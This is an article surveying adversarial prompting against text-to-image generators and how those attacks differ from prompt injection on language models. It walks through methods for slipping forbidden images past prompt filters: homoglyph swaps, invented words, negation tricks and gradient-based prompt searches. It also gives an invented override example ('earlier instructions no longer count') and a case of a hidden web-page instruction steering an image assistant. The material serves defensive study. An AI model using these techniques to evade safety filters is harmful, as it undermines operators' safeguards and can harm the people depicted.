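# Prompt injection and adversarial prompting in text-to-image systems: how attacks differ from those on language models

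## How an image generator uses a prompt, and what counts as an attack

A text-to-image system is software that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Early versions appeared in the mid-2010s and drew tiny, crude scenes. In 2022, DALL-E 2, Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produced pictures that looked almost like photographs, and such systems have since become ordinary consumer products. The core of each system is an image generator, the model that turns the text into a picture. The operator usually adds an interface, filters that check the text and the finished picture, and often a language model that rewrites the prompt. The whole deployed product is called an image service.

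An adversarial prompt is text chosen to make a system produce an output that its operator or user did not intend. The best-known kind gets a forbidden picture past the filters. Writers on the subject borrow much of their vocabulary from work on language models, especially "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", and often use the two terms interchangeably. How well these terms fit depends on how an image generator processes text, which is quite different from how a chatbot processes a message.

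### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall" into Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022 whose weights (the numbers set in training) anyone can download. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network called the text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, one for each token. These vectors are the prompt's embedding, and they are the only form in which the rest of the generator receives the text. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion's encoder is typically taken, already trained, from CLIP, a system OpenAI built for another purpose.

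That purpose was matching pictures with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. They first tried to have a model predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of telling which caption belonged to which picture. In each round of training the networks embed N pictures and N captions, and the software compares every picture with every caption. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training raises it for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. If s(i, j) is the scaled similarity of picture i and caption j, the quantity that training drives down is

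```
L = −(1/2N) · Σ_i [ log( exp s(i,i) / Σ_j exp s(i,j) )
                  + log( exp s(i,i) / Σ_j exp s(j,i) ) ]
```

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for a picture, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for a caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 matching picture-caption pairs, so each batch also produced more than a billion mismatched pairs.

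This procedure trains the encoder to place a text near the pictures that tend to go with it, and doesn't reward following instructions. The encoder treats a description, a command and a string of fragments in the same way. Its tokeniser puts everything into lower case and has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It stops after 76 tokens, so the end of a very long prompt has no effect unless the surrounding software splits the prompt up. A word outside the vocabulary is broken into smaller pieces, and each piece gets a vector like any other, so the encoder processes even gibberish as normal input.

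*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, in which the generator works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, because working on every pixel takes far more computing. During training, software adds random noise to the latent of a real picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's embedding. To make a new picture, the generator starts with a latent of pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time. Hugging Face's tutorial *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* puts the usual number of steps at 50 and shows a clearly worse picture after 15. A decoder then expands the final latent into the finished picture in a single pass.

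The prompt comes into this loop through an operation called cross-attention. For each position in the latent the network computes a query vector, and for each token of the prompt a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d ) · V
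```

Q comes from the latent, K and V come from the embedding, and d is the dimension of the vectors. Most of the weight should fall on "bicycle" where a wheel is forming, and on "brick" and "wall" in the background. Researchers can plot each word's weights as a map over the picture. In *CoCoNO* (2024), the maps for "cow" and "buffalo" have high values where each animal stands.

Generators also exaggerate the prompt's effect, by a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked out. During training the software now and then drops the caption and puts an empty token in its place, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with a text and without. While drawing, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the generator combines them:

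```
ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)
```

Here z is the current latent, c the prompt's embedding, ε(z, c) the noise the network predicts with the prompt, ε(z) the noise it predicts without it, and w the guidance strength. With s = 1 + w, the formula becomes ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]. The difference in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and s multiplies it. Hugging Face gives 7.5 as the default for s. If the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it at some point in the latent, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. A larger s makes the picture match the prompt more closely and the results less varied.

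Unlike a chatbot, the network in this loop cannot refuse a request, because its only output is an estimate of noise, which it returns for whatever vectors the encoder supplies. Developers must therefore use other software to refuse requests, or alter the generator itself so that it no longer produces a chosen concept (concept erasure). The same prompt also gives a different picture from each sample of starting noise, so an attacker learns little from a single success or failure.

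Stable Diffusion is old by the standards of the field. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that its successor, SDXL, has a second text encoder and a main network three times as large. Some generators use a language encoder such as T5 instead of the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion. Commercial generators such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2 (April 2026) are proprietary, so outsiders can study them only as black boxes, through their inputs and outputs. With an open model, outsiders have white-box access to the weights and can calculate how a change in the prompt will affect the image.

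### The service as a function

Two checks usually stand on either side of the generator. A prompt filter F examines the text and returns 1 if it objects and 0 if it does not. An image checker H does the same for the finished picture. With G for the generator, p for the prompt and z for the random starting noise, the service S is

```
S(p, z) = blocked      if F(p) = 1 or H(G(p, z)) = 1
S(p, z) = G(p, z)      otherwise
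```

If F rejects the prompt, the generator never runs, whereas H can reject a picture only after the service has used the compute to generate it. Real services vary this arrangement. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) lists three usual safeguards: filters on the prompt, classifiers that work on its embedding, and moderation of the picture after generation. The embedding classifier is part of F in the formula, but it checks vectors instead of words. If a service has a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or alters the user's text, G receives the rewritten prompt instead of p.

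The formula also shows that an attack succeeds only if F and H both return 0 and the picture contains the forbidden content. A prompt can easily meet the first two conditions but not the third, for example if it is so garbled that the generator draws something harmless. Counting every prompt that passes the filters as a success therefore overstates how well the attack works. Disguising the text to pass F can also make the third condition harder to meet, because the disguise may keep G from drawing the forbidden content. Attacks are possible because of the filter-generator gap: F and G are separate models and represent the same text differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which exploits this mismatch directly, calls it the filter-generator discrepancy.

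### How a language model reads its context

In a chatbot, by contrast, when someone sends a message, the operator's software assembles one long sequence of tokens from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the new message, and any web pages or documents the software has fetched. The language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The answer is a continuation of the whole sequence, regardless of who wrote each part.

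The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security problems of language models to this arrangement. Data and instructions arrive through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can insert an instruction. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025), the software developer who popularized the term "prompt injection", explains that he chose it because of this similarity in *Prompt injection*, his ongoing series of blog posts.

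*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that has covered image generators since its January 2025 edition, illustrates the mechanism with an invented exchange. An operator's program puts a rule in front of every message: the model may write only harmless text that it is convinced is true. A user asks for an article reporting that, according to science, domestic cats are dogs, and the model declines. The user asks again and adds that earlier instructions no longer count. The program puts the same rule in front of this message, but the model now receives both the rule and its cancellation, and it writes the article.

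Operators use special tokens to mark where each party's text begins, but the tokens help less than one would hope. Willison describes an experiment in which researchers reworded attack texts so that they looked less like the text that usually follows a given token. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%, even though a human reader would see no difference in meaning. The model had been relying partly on style to identify each party's text.

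Telling Stable Diffusion on its own to ignore earlier instructions has no such effect, because the input contains no earlier instructions. The encoder turns the added words into vectors, which influence the image along with those for "bicycle" and "wall".

### Jailbreaks and injections

NIST's online glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits "the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" written by someone the system trusts more, such as the application's designer. Concatenation means joining texts end to end. Willison doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless it joins trusted and untrusted text. NIST calls the attack direct when the system's main user supplies the untrusted text, and indirect when a third party plants it in material the system will read, such as a web page or document. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user.

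NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on what a model may produce. Because this definition depends on the attacker's purpose, while the definition of injection depends on the method, an attack can be both. Willison points out that many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and anyone who overrides those rules with a typed instruction has jailbroken the application through an injection.

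Sources differ on how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. An earlier edition of NIST's report counted jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Alt and colleagues call an attack jailbreaking if it defeats a safeguard that developers have trained into the model, and prompt injection if the safeguard consists of written instructions. Their scheme has no name for attacks on F and H, the safeguards that attackers most often face in image services, because these are neither inside the generator nor written into its input. NIST's broader wording covers such attacks. On that reading, a jailbreak is any attack in which the user gets a system to produce what its safeguards forbid.

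Three situations show what the definitions do.

Someone types a prompt into a bare generator, for instance a copy of Stable Diffusion running at home. No other party's text joins the prompt, so prompt injection is impossible, however strange the wording. If the copy has no filter and no erased concepts, there is nothing to jailbreak either. Put F in front of it and jailbreaks become possible, but injection still does not, because an ordinary classifier reads the prompt and returns a verdict without adding anything to it. (A filter that is itself a language model, with written instructions of its own, is a different matter.)

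In the second situation, the service has hidden instructions. Willison's example is the version of DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, where a language model received a long list of written rules about which pictures to request and how. It received the user's message and the operator's rules in one sequence, as a chatbot does. Alt and colleagues conclude that image generators behind such a language model are open to prompt injection in much the same way as language models. However, the injection acts on the language model, and the generator only draws the prompt it receives. A user of the same service who leaves the rules alone and finds a wording that F fails to detect has carried out a jailbreak, not an injection.

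Some operators add a few fixed words, such as "soft watercolour", to every prompt and send the result straight to the text encoder. If a user writes "sharp photograph" to counteract them, the case is borderline. It literally fits NIST's wording, because untrusted text is combined with trusted text, but the trusted text is only more description. The two phrases compete for influence on the picture, and the worst outcome is a photograph where the operator wanted a watercolour.

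In the third situation, the attacker is an outsider. A user asks an assistant to make a poster from the web page of a village fair, and the page contains a line, invisible to visitors, telling any AI system to put a certain brand of lemonade in the picture. The user gets an advertisement they didn't ask for. This is indirect prompt injection, which *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated against applications built on language models. The paper also includes an early case in which an image carried the injection. The image led LLaVA, a model that takes pictures and text and answers in text, to misidentify what it was shown. The attack targeted the language part of the model, unlike older attacks that alter pixels to mislead a vision network. Alt and colleagues thought the danger mostly theoretical for image generators. As of January 2025, they knew of no realistic scenario in which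 an indirect injection caused harm attributable to the generated picture itself.

The published attacks on image generators mostly resemble the first situation with a filter added. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* traces the automated ones back to SneakyPrompt, which used reinforcement learning to find prompts that passed the filters and still produced forbidden images. *Mind the Gap* also aims to get past the safeguards while keeping what the original prompt would have shown. Neither attack needs the attacker's text to be combined with a higher-trust prompt, so both are jailbreaks. Calling them injections suggests a weakness that a generator on its own does not have.

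The name given to an attack affects which defence people choose. One remedy NIST lists for direct injection is to separate the user's text more clearly from the operator's, for example by wrapping it in tags. This may protect a language model in front of the generator, but it doesn't help a filter that fails to recognise a paraphrase. Willison warns of the opposite mistake, which is buying a detector trained on jailbreaks and expecting it to stop injections. A planted request for lemonade contains no forbidden content for such a detector to flag.

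### Three aims

Attackers also differ in what they want. The first aim is to get a forbidden picture. The attacker in this case is the user, who knows what the picture should look like and can keep trying. NIST classifies this as enabling misuse. The attack targets the operator's rules and usually harms other people, such as someone whose likeness appears in the picture.

A different attacker wants an innocent user to get the wrong picture. NIST calls this a violation of integrity, in which the system works against its intended purpose and serves someone else's. Alt and colleagues mention pictures that make no sense or don't show what the prompt described. The attacker needs a way into another person's request, such as a web page, an uploaded file or a prompt that people copy from a forum. Checks F and H give little protection because they look for forbidden content. If the user asked for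 a red bicycle, both will pass a picture of a blue one, since finding the fault requires comparing the picture with what the user wanted.

The remaining aim is to read or override the hidden instructions. NIST counts the theft of such instructions as a privacy attack, and Alt and colleagues add that a stolen system prompt helps an attacker prepare later injections. Both reading and overriding require a service that has hidden instructions and, in practice, a language model that can be induced to repeat or disregard them. Overriding them need not lead to anything forbidden, since a user may only want to remove a house style. A related attack that NIST describes, PromptStealer, needs only a generated image. It reconstructs the prompt behind the image, using a captioning model for the subject and a classifier for the style words. This harms people who sell prompts but does not expose the operator's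 instructions.

Poisoning the training data is a different kind of attack, since it changes the generator before anyone types a prompt.

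## Why a filter and a generator read the same words differently

Suppose an operator bans pictures of umbrellas and enforces the ban with a prompt filter in front of the generator. The filter was trained on texts that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and it returns a verdict, while the generator's text encoder was trained on pictures and captions and returns vectors that guide the drawing. The two usually also split words into tokens differently. These differences don't matter for most prompts. The filter blocks "a woman with an umbrella", for example, which would have produced an umbrella. But for some prompts the filter's verdict won't match what the generator draws, and attackers look for the ones that pass the filter and still produce an umbrella.

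*Mind the Gap* states the attacker's goal as a pair of conditions. Let p be the original prompt, p′ an altered version and c a visual concept such as "umbrella". A_F(p, c) stands for how recognisable c is to the filter in p, and A_G(p, c) for how recognisable it is to the generator. The ideal alteration satisfies

```
A_F(p′, c) ≪ A_F(p, c)     and     A_G(p′, c) ≈ A_G(p, c)
```

The concept becomes much less recognisable to the filter but stays about as recognisable to the generator. In an invented example, A_F might fall from 0.95 to 0.10 while A_G falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, and the picture shows an umbrella. If A_G also falls to 0.20, the prompt still passes the filter, but the picture probably shows a wet street and no umbrella.

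Nobody can observe either quantity directly, so the attack in *Mind the Gap* estimates them on surrogate models, which are accessible models that stand in for the real target. Each candidate alteration gets a score

```
Q = g · P
```

where g is 1 if the alteration makes the text less suspicious on the filter side and 0 if it does not. P estimates how much of the concept survives, mainly from the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the old and new text. Only alterations with a score above zero go forward. P is a rough guide, because it compares two texts and ignores everything that happens between the embedding and the finished picture.

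### Words in pieces

CLIP's tokeniser splits unknown words into pieces, so even gibberish can steer a picture. This first drew wide attention in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator that newer models have since replaced. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for pictures containing writing, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles came out as gibberish. When the researchers typed the gibberish back in as a prompt, one nonsense word produced vegetables and a two-word phrase produced birds. They suggested that the model had developed a hidden vocabulary, though they admitted that robust examples were hard to find. A phrase that seemed to mean insects produced them in only about half of the pictures.

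The claim spread quickly and met objections. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, the research analyst Benjamin Hilton got sea-related things when he added "3D render" to the insect phrase, and grandmothers when he added a word for cartoons. Vice quoted his best guess that the results were random chance, though he conceded that the bird phrase gave birds every time. Daras replied that an attack need not always work, since a system that fails one time in ten already has a security problem. An article in The Conversation called a secret language unlikely and pointed out that few people had access to DALL-E 2, so the public saw only hand-picked examples.

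The bird phrase has a more ordinary explanation, at least in part. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, ran it through CLIP's tokeniser and found that it begins with the same pieces as Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. The encoder may have received fragments that captions had already linked to birds, which fits the conjecture of Daras and Dimakis that the phrase's vector lies close to that of "bird". Shared pieces don't explain everything, because deleting single characters from the gibberish changed the pictures in oddly specific ways, as The Conversation noted. But an attacker needs only one string that the encoder maps close to the right vector, which doesn't require a language with stable meanings.

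Millière then produced such strings on purpose. He combined fragments of the same noun from several European languages into words that mean nothing to a human reader, and DALL-E 2 drew the birds, butterflies, rabbits and cliffs he intended. Other invented words contained no real fragments and only resembled Latin species names or brands of medicine, but they also produced pictures of the expected kind. He published sample pictures but no success rates. Several of the words also worked in DALL-E mini, which has a different design, training set and tokeniser, so the associations don't depend entirely on one tokeniser. One butterfly word, however, produced mushrooms there. A filter that checks prompts against a list of banned words can't cover every such invention.

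Replacing a single character in a prompt can change the picture. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced one letter in a plain description of a sunny city with a Greek letter that looks the same, and DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture. They then took the difference between CLIP's embeddings of Latin and non-Latin characters and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt in Stable Diffusion. The same cultural shift appeared although the prompt had not changed, which points to the text encoder as the cause. In a statistical test, CLIP's encoder linked characters from all five scripts they tried with the matching cultures, while a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant link.

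Those experiments did not include a filter. *Mind the Gap* measures how look-alike characters affect one. Many text classifiers build on BERT, an older language model whose tokeniser replaces a word it cannot represent with a single placeholder for "unknown". This discards the whole word, whereas CLIP's tokeniser always keeps some pieces of it. The experimenters took three banned words, swapped one letter for each of 31 look-alikes, and put the results into ten prompts. The classifier's verdict flipped from unsafe to safe in 63.3% of cases when the swap triggered the placeholder, and in 6.4% when it did not. So losing the word matters far more than its odd spelling, at least for this classifier and these three words.

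Odd spelling can also ruin the attacker's picture. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested SDXL with character changes chosen to push the embedding as far as possible from the original. After two changes, SDXL drew something completely different for two of the first five captions in a standard collection. Replacing its encoders with hardened ones kept the pictures much closer to the captions. For look-alike characters, Struppek and colleagues had already removed almost all of the cultural shift with 500 steps of extra training, which barely affected picture quality.

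Such repairs help a user whose prompt someone else has tampered with, but they don't stop a user who is trying to get past a filter. By the two conditions above, they could even help that user, because A_G now stays high after a disguise while A_F still falls. The filter therefore needs the same repair. Struppek and colleagues suggest converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters before processing the prompt, but warn that strict rules of this kind would exclude people who write names and places in other scripts.

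### Words without grammar

Even when every word is spelled correctly, a filter and an encoder can interpret a sentence differently. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP can distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP had to match a picture to one of two captions with the roles swapped, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. It did little better, at 62%, when it had to match properties to objects, such as telling a black jacket under a blue sky from a blue jacket under a black sky. A model with such scores treats a sentence almost as a bag of words, largely ignoring their order.

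Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training, in which the model has to pick an image's true caption from a large batch. The other captions mostly describe other things, so recognising the objects is usually enough. They tested this by shuffling the words of every caption in two standard collections. Most of the models they tried were only slightly worse at matching the shuffled captions to pictures, which means the training does little to make a model learn grammar.

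CLIP has more trouble with negation than with word order. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP choose the right description of a photograph from four. On one collection, it scored 82% when the right answer named something in the photograph and 3% when the right answer said something was absent. Guessing would have given 25%, so the models were making a consistent mistake, often choosing a sentence that denied an object was there when it was. For a photograph of a dog, "this image does not include a dog" contains the word "dog", and the match on that word outweighs the "not". Increasing the encoder's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not improve the results.

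These experiments reduce a whole sentence to one vector and compare it with a picture. Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for every token, and those vectors may hold more information about grammar than the comparison reveals. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) draws a similar distinction between matching text with pictures and working within one medium. CLIP's scores are therefore only indirect evidence about generators. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) provided early direct evidence in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, which found that DALL-E 2 drew both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same picture and that a word describing one object could alter another.

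A filter built on a language model is much better at grammar, so it reads "a street with no umbrella" as complying with a ban on umbrellas, while a generator that gives little weight to "no" draws one. *Mind the Gap* tested how one such filter, Qwen3Guard, handles negation when labeling text unsafe, controversial or safe. In 2,856 trials where the filter labeled a banned word unsafe on its own, adding a negation removed that label 74.2% of the time. The share fell to 51.2% when look-alike characters also disguised the word, a technique meant to defeat simpler classifiers, which may spot the banned word even after a negation. The experimenters tested short phrases outside full prompts and counted "controversial" as a pass, so an operator who blocks both unsafe and controversial text would see lower figures.

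### What the gap is worth to an attacker

The main experiment in *Mind the Gap* used 150 prompts for forbidden pictures, 120 of them for adult content and the rest for violence, politics, racism and similar themes. It combined two filters, the classifier DistilBert-NSFW and the language model ShieldGemma, with three versions of Stable Diffusion, for six filter-generator pairs. The attack composed its prompts entirely on surrogates, without querying the target. An attempt counted as a success if the prompt passed the filter and an automatic judge found at least one of four pictures unsafe. The average success rate was 29.2% under the judge MHSC and 33.3% under Q16, though such judges make mistakes. With one picture per prompt, the averages fell to 23.6% and 26.0%.

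| Filter | Prompts that passed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBert-NSFW | 75.3% | 50.0% / 53.3% | 18.7% / 32.7% | 35.3% / 36.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 49.3% | 32.0% / 32.7% | 14.0% / 22.7% | 25.3% / 22.7% |

The last three columns give success with four pictures, under MHSC and then Q16. On average 62.3% of prompts got past the filters, and only about half of those led to a picture that counted as a success. The classifier was the easier filter to fool, as one would expect if it depends more on individual words.

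The averages are about 8 and 12 percentage points above those of the best of five earlier attacks. It is harder to say how much of that improvement comes from the gap. Without the score Q to screen alterations in advance, the same attack still reached 25.7% and 28.8%, so the screening added roughly four points. But even the unscreened version searched for prompts with a low risk on the surrogate filters and a high similarity to the original in CLIP's embedding. These are the same two conditions in another form, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

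The attack also worked on GPT-Image-2, with success rates of 26.7% and 40.0% on a smaller sample, after 93.3% of the prompts had passed. OpenAI doesn't disclose the safeguards or the text encoder, so this result doesn't show why the prompts carry over to a commercial service.

### Newer text encoders

Most of the explanations so far are based on CLIP, but generators have been moving away from it. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model that handles complex syntax better. *GRAN-TED* (2025) describes newer generators that take their text features from large language models. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image are among them. The software feeds the prompt to the language model, collects the vectors that its layers compute, in some designs averaging them over all layers, and passes the result to the network that generates the image. The language model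 never writes a reply, so any refusals it learned in training go unused.

The results in the table above count against the idea that giving a generator a better grasp of language, by adding the T5 text encoder, is a sufficient defence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated in 2022 that Google's Imagen handled composition better than its rivals because it used T5. SDXL has only CLIP encoders, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds T5. With identical prompts and filters, the attack did at least as well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in all four comparisons, although its search had used CLIP to judge similarity. The two generators differ in many other ways, including their training data, so this is only a rough test of the encoder.

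The evidence on FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, which *Mind the Gap* did not test, comes from ordinary prompts that contain a negation, with no filter and no attacker. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) generated pictures in pairs, one with a prompt that asked for a thing and one with a prompt that excluded it. Human raters still saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the negated pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Only 6.2% of pairs showed the thing when it was requested and omitted it when it was excluded. The raters often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the general tendency to include excluded things is clear.

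Some commercial models do better. Gautam and colleagues also scored six generators automatically, subtracting how strongly the concept appeared in the picture from the negated prompt from how strongly it appeared in the picture from the positive one. A perfect score would be 1. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar lead, while Midjourney v7 was no better than the open models.

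Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, avoided one weakness of such tests by requiring every named object to appear, so that a generator could not satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. They scored each picture with object detectors and similar tools:

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
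| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |

The newer generators are about twice as good at drawing what a prompt asks for but no better at leaving out what it excludes. Part of the old model's score on exclusions is luck, because a generator that often fails to make a cup red when asked will often produce a non-red cup by accident. Across eleven generators, the largest group of failures (41.5%) was pictures that showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

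Elfatairy and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a CLIP encoder specially trained on negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, and because the two runs used different guidance strengths, the encoder may not have caused even that small gain. They point out that separate vectors for "red" and "not red" are useful only if the drawing network has learned to act on the difference. Using a language model doesn't guarantee good handling of negation in tasks that involve pictures, either. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions with negation and found significant limitations.

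On this evidence, newer encoders still have the weakness with negation. For other disguises, a better encoder could widen the gap. If it can handle misspellings, indirect descriptions and many languages, more disguised prompts will keep A_G high, and the filter will have to improve at the same pace. Millière suggested in 2022 that larger models with more training data might be more vulnerable to his made-up words. Testing this would require putting the same filter in front of generators that differ only in their encoder.

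### Ciphers and rare languages

Attackers disguise requests to language models too, for example by writing them in a cipher or in a language that was rare in the model's safety training. Suppose a chatbot may not give out bread recipes, and a user asks for one in a letter-shift cipher. The attack works only if the model decodes the question correctly and writes a usable recipe. A weak model may be safe simply because it can't decode the text. A strong model can, but it may also recognise the request and decline, because the network that decodes the request has also learned to refuse.

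A generator with a CLIP encoder skips all of these steps. It needs only vectors close enough to those of the forbidden concept, and it cannot refuse. Some disguises are therefore easier and others harder. One of Millière's words can work even though it has no meaning in any language. The letter-shift cipher would probably fail, because it turns "umbrella" into pieces that were never associated with umbrellas in captions. Because closeness is a matter of degree, an embedding that is somewhat off may still produce a recognisable umbrella, whereas a chatbot usually can't usefully answer a question it has only half decoded.

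Rare languages fall between the two cases. A chatbot must have learned enough of the language to follow a request, while a generator only needs to have learned which pictures go with a few of its words or parts of words. Millière compares his invented words to earlier attacks that confused multilingual language models by mixing languages.

The contrast is weaker when the text encoder is itself a large language model, since its vectors may capture the meaning of a sentence that CLIP would have treated as fragments. But this encoder still does not write out intermediate steps, so a difficult cipher is unlikely to work. If the service has a prompt rewriter, the rewriter can decode the cipher and give the generator a plain description of an umbrella. The attack then depends on a language model's understanding, as it does with a chatbot.

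## Searching automatically for adversarial prompts

Millière put his made-up words together by hand. Most attacks published since then use software that proposes changes to a prompt, scores each version and keeps the best. The choice of score, or objective, matters a great deal because the search finds prompts that raise it, even if they are useless to the attacker.

### Two objectives

The best-known search against language models is greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the user's request alone and adds a string of tokens, the suffix, after it. Take the chatbot that may not give out bread recipes. The search can't sensibly aim at one particular recipe, since many would do and any single one may be improbable. It aims at the opening of a compliant answer, such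 as "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", and tries to lower

```
L = −log p(opening | request + suffix)
```

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an opening has four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.073 and L is 2.6. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.8 raises the product to 0.58 and lowers L to 0.54. A model that begins with those words usually goes on to give the recipe. The opening repeats the request because a suffix telling the model to forget the recipe and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

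Tokens are discrete, so the search can't change one slightly and measure the effect. Instead, it uses the gradient to estimate how L would change if a different token stood at each position, shortlists replacements, and computes L exactly for a sample of them. On Vicuna, an open language model, Zou and colleagues got the exact target text in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for an older method that considers only one position at each step.

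For an image generator, the corresponding search is

```
maximise  cos( E(p′), E(t) )     subject to     F(p′) = 0
```

Here E is the text encoder, t the forbidden prompt, p′ the new prompt and F the prompt filter. The attacker can run a copy of the encoder locally and compute E(t) in advance, so the target is a known point in the embedding space. The gradient shows which changes to the prompt move its embedding towards that point.

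A text encoder cannot refuse a prompt, so once the search finds one whose embedding is close enough to the target, only the filter or the image checker can prevent the forbidden picture. A search against a chatbot has to change how the model responds, because a chatbot can understand a request and still refuse it.

Imagine a service that forbids red balloons. Its filter scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at 0.50 or above. The search has three candidates, with invented scores:

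| Candidate | Similarity to "a red balloon" | Filter score | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a bright red balloon" | 0.96 | 0.98 | block |
| "a round scarlet party decoration on a string" | 0.81 | 0.30 | pass |
| "a sunny afternoon at the fair" | 0.42 | 0.03 | pass |

The search selects the party decoration prompt because it has the higher similarity of the two that pass, and the next round starts from variations on it. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, only the afternoon at the fair passes, so the search selects it even though the picture would probably contain no balloon. A sensible search therefore also sets a minimum similarity.

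Even then, the objective is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if forbidden content gets past the safeguards and the picture resembles what the original prompt described. A high similarity between two embeddings guarantees neither. Earlier searches used this similarity as their objective because computing a gradient through the whole service requires access to every component's weights and a prohibitive amount of computation.

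### Following a gradient

MMA-Diffusion (2024) applies the embedding objective directly. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024), the attack uses gradients through the text encoder to adjust the prompt until its embedding is close to the target prompt's, while keeping sensitive words out. An attacker needs the weights of the target model's text encoder or a similar one, but doesn't have to generate any images during the search.

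The search is still slow. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it for 1,000 rounds per prompt, which took about 22 minutes on one graphics card. They used three collections of 100 prompts for adult content. Against a filter with a list of banned words, between 27% and 59% of the altered prompts passed, compared with 9% to 46% of the originals. Against a trained text classifier, at most 5% of the altered prompts passed, compared with 10% to 15% of the originals. Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to the search turning the prompts into unreadable strings. A classifier can easily learn to detect such strings, which a list of banned words would miss.

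Prompting4Debugging, first released in 2023, takes its gradient from the denoiser, the network that predicts the noise. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain its method in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*. It searches for a prompt that makes a generator with a safety mechanism predict the same noise as a version without one. A noise prediction is much closer to the finished picture than an embedding. The method suits generators with an erased concept, because the original generator is the obvious choice for the unprotected version.

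In return, the attacker needs more access and better hardware. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the search used 36 GB of graphics memory, four times as much as MMA-Diffusion. They also couldn't apply it to Stable Diffusion 2.1 or 3 because they lacked an unprotected version for comparison.

### Learning from the service's answers

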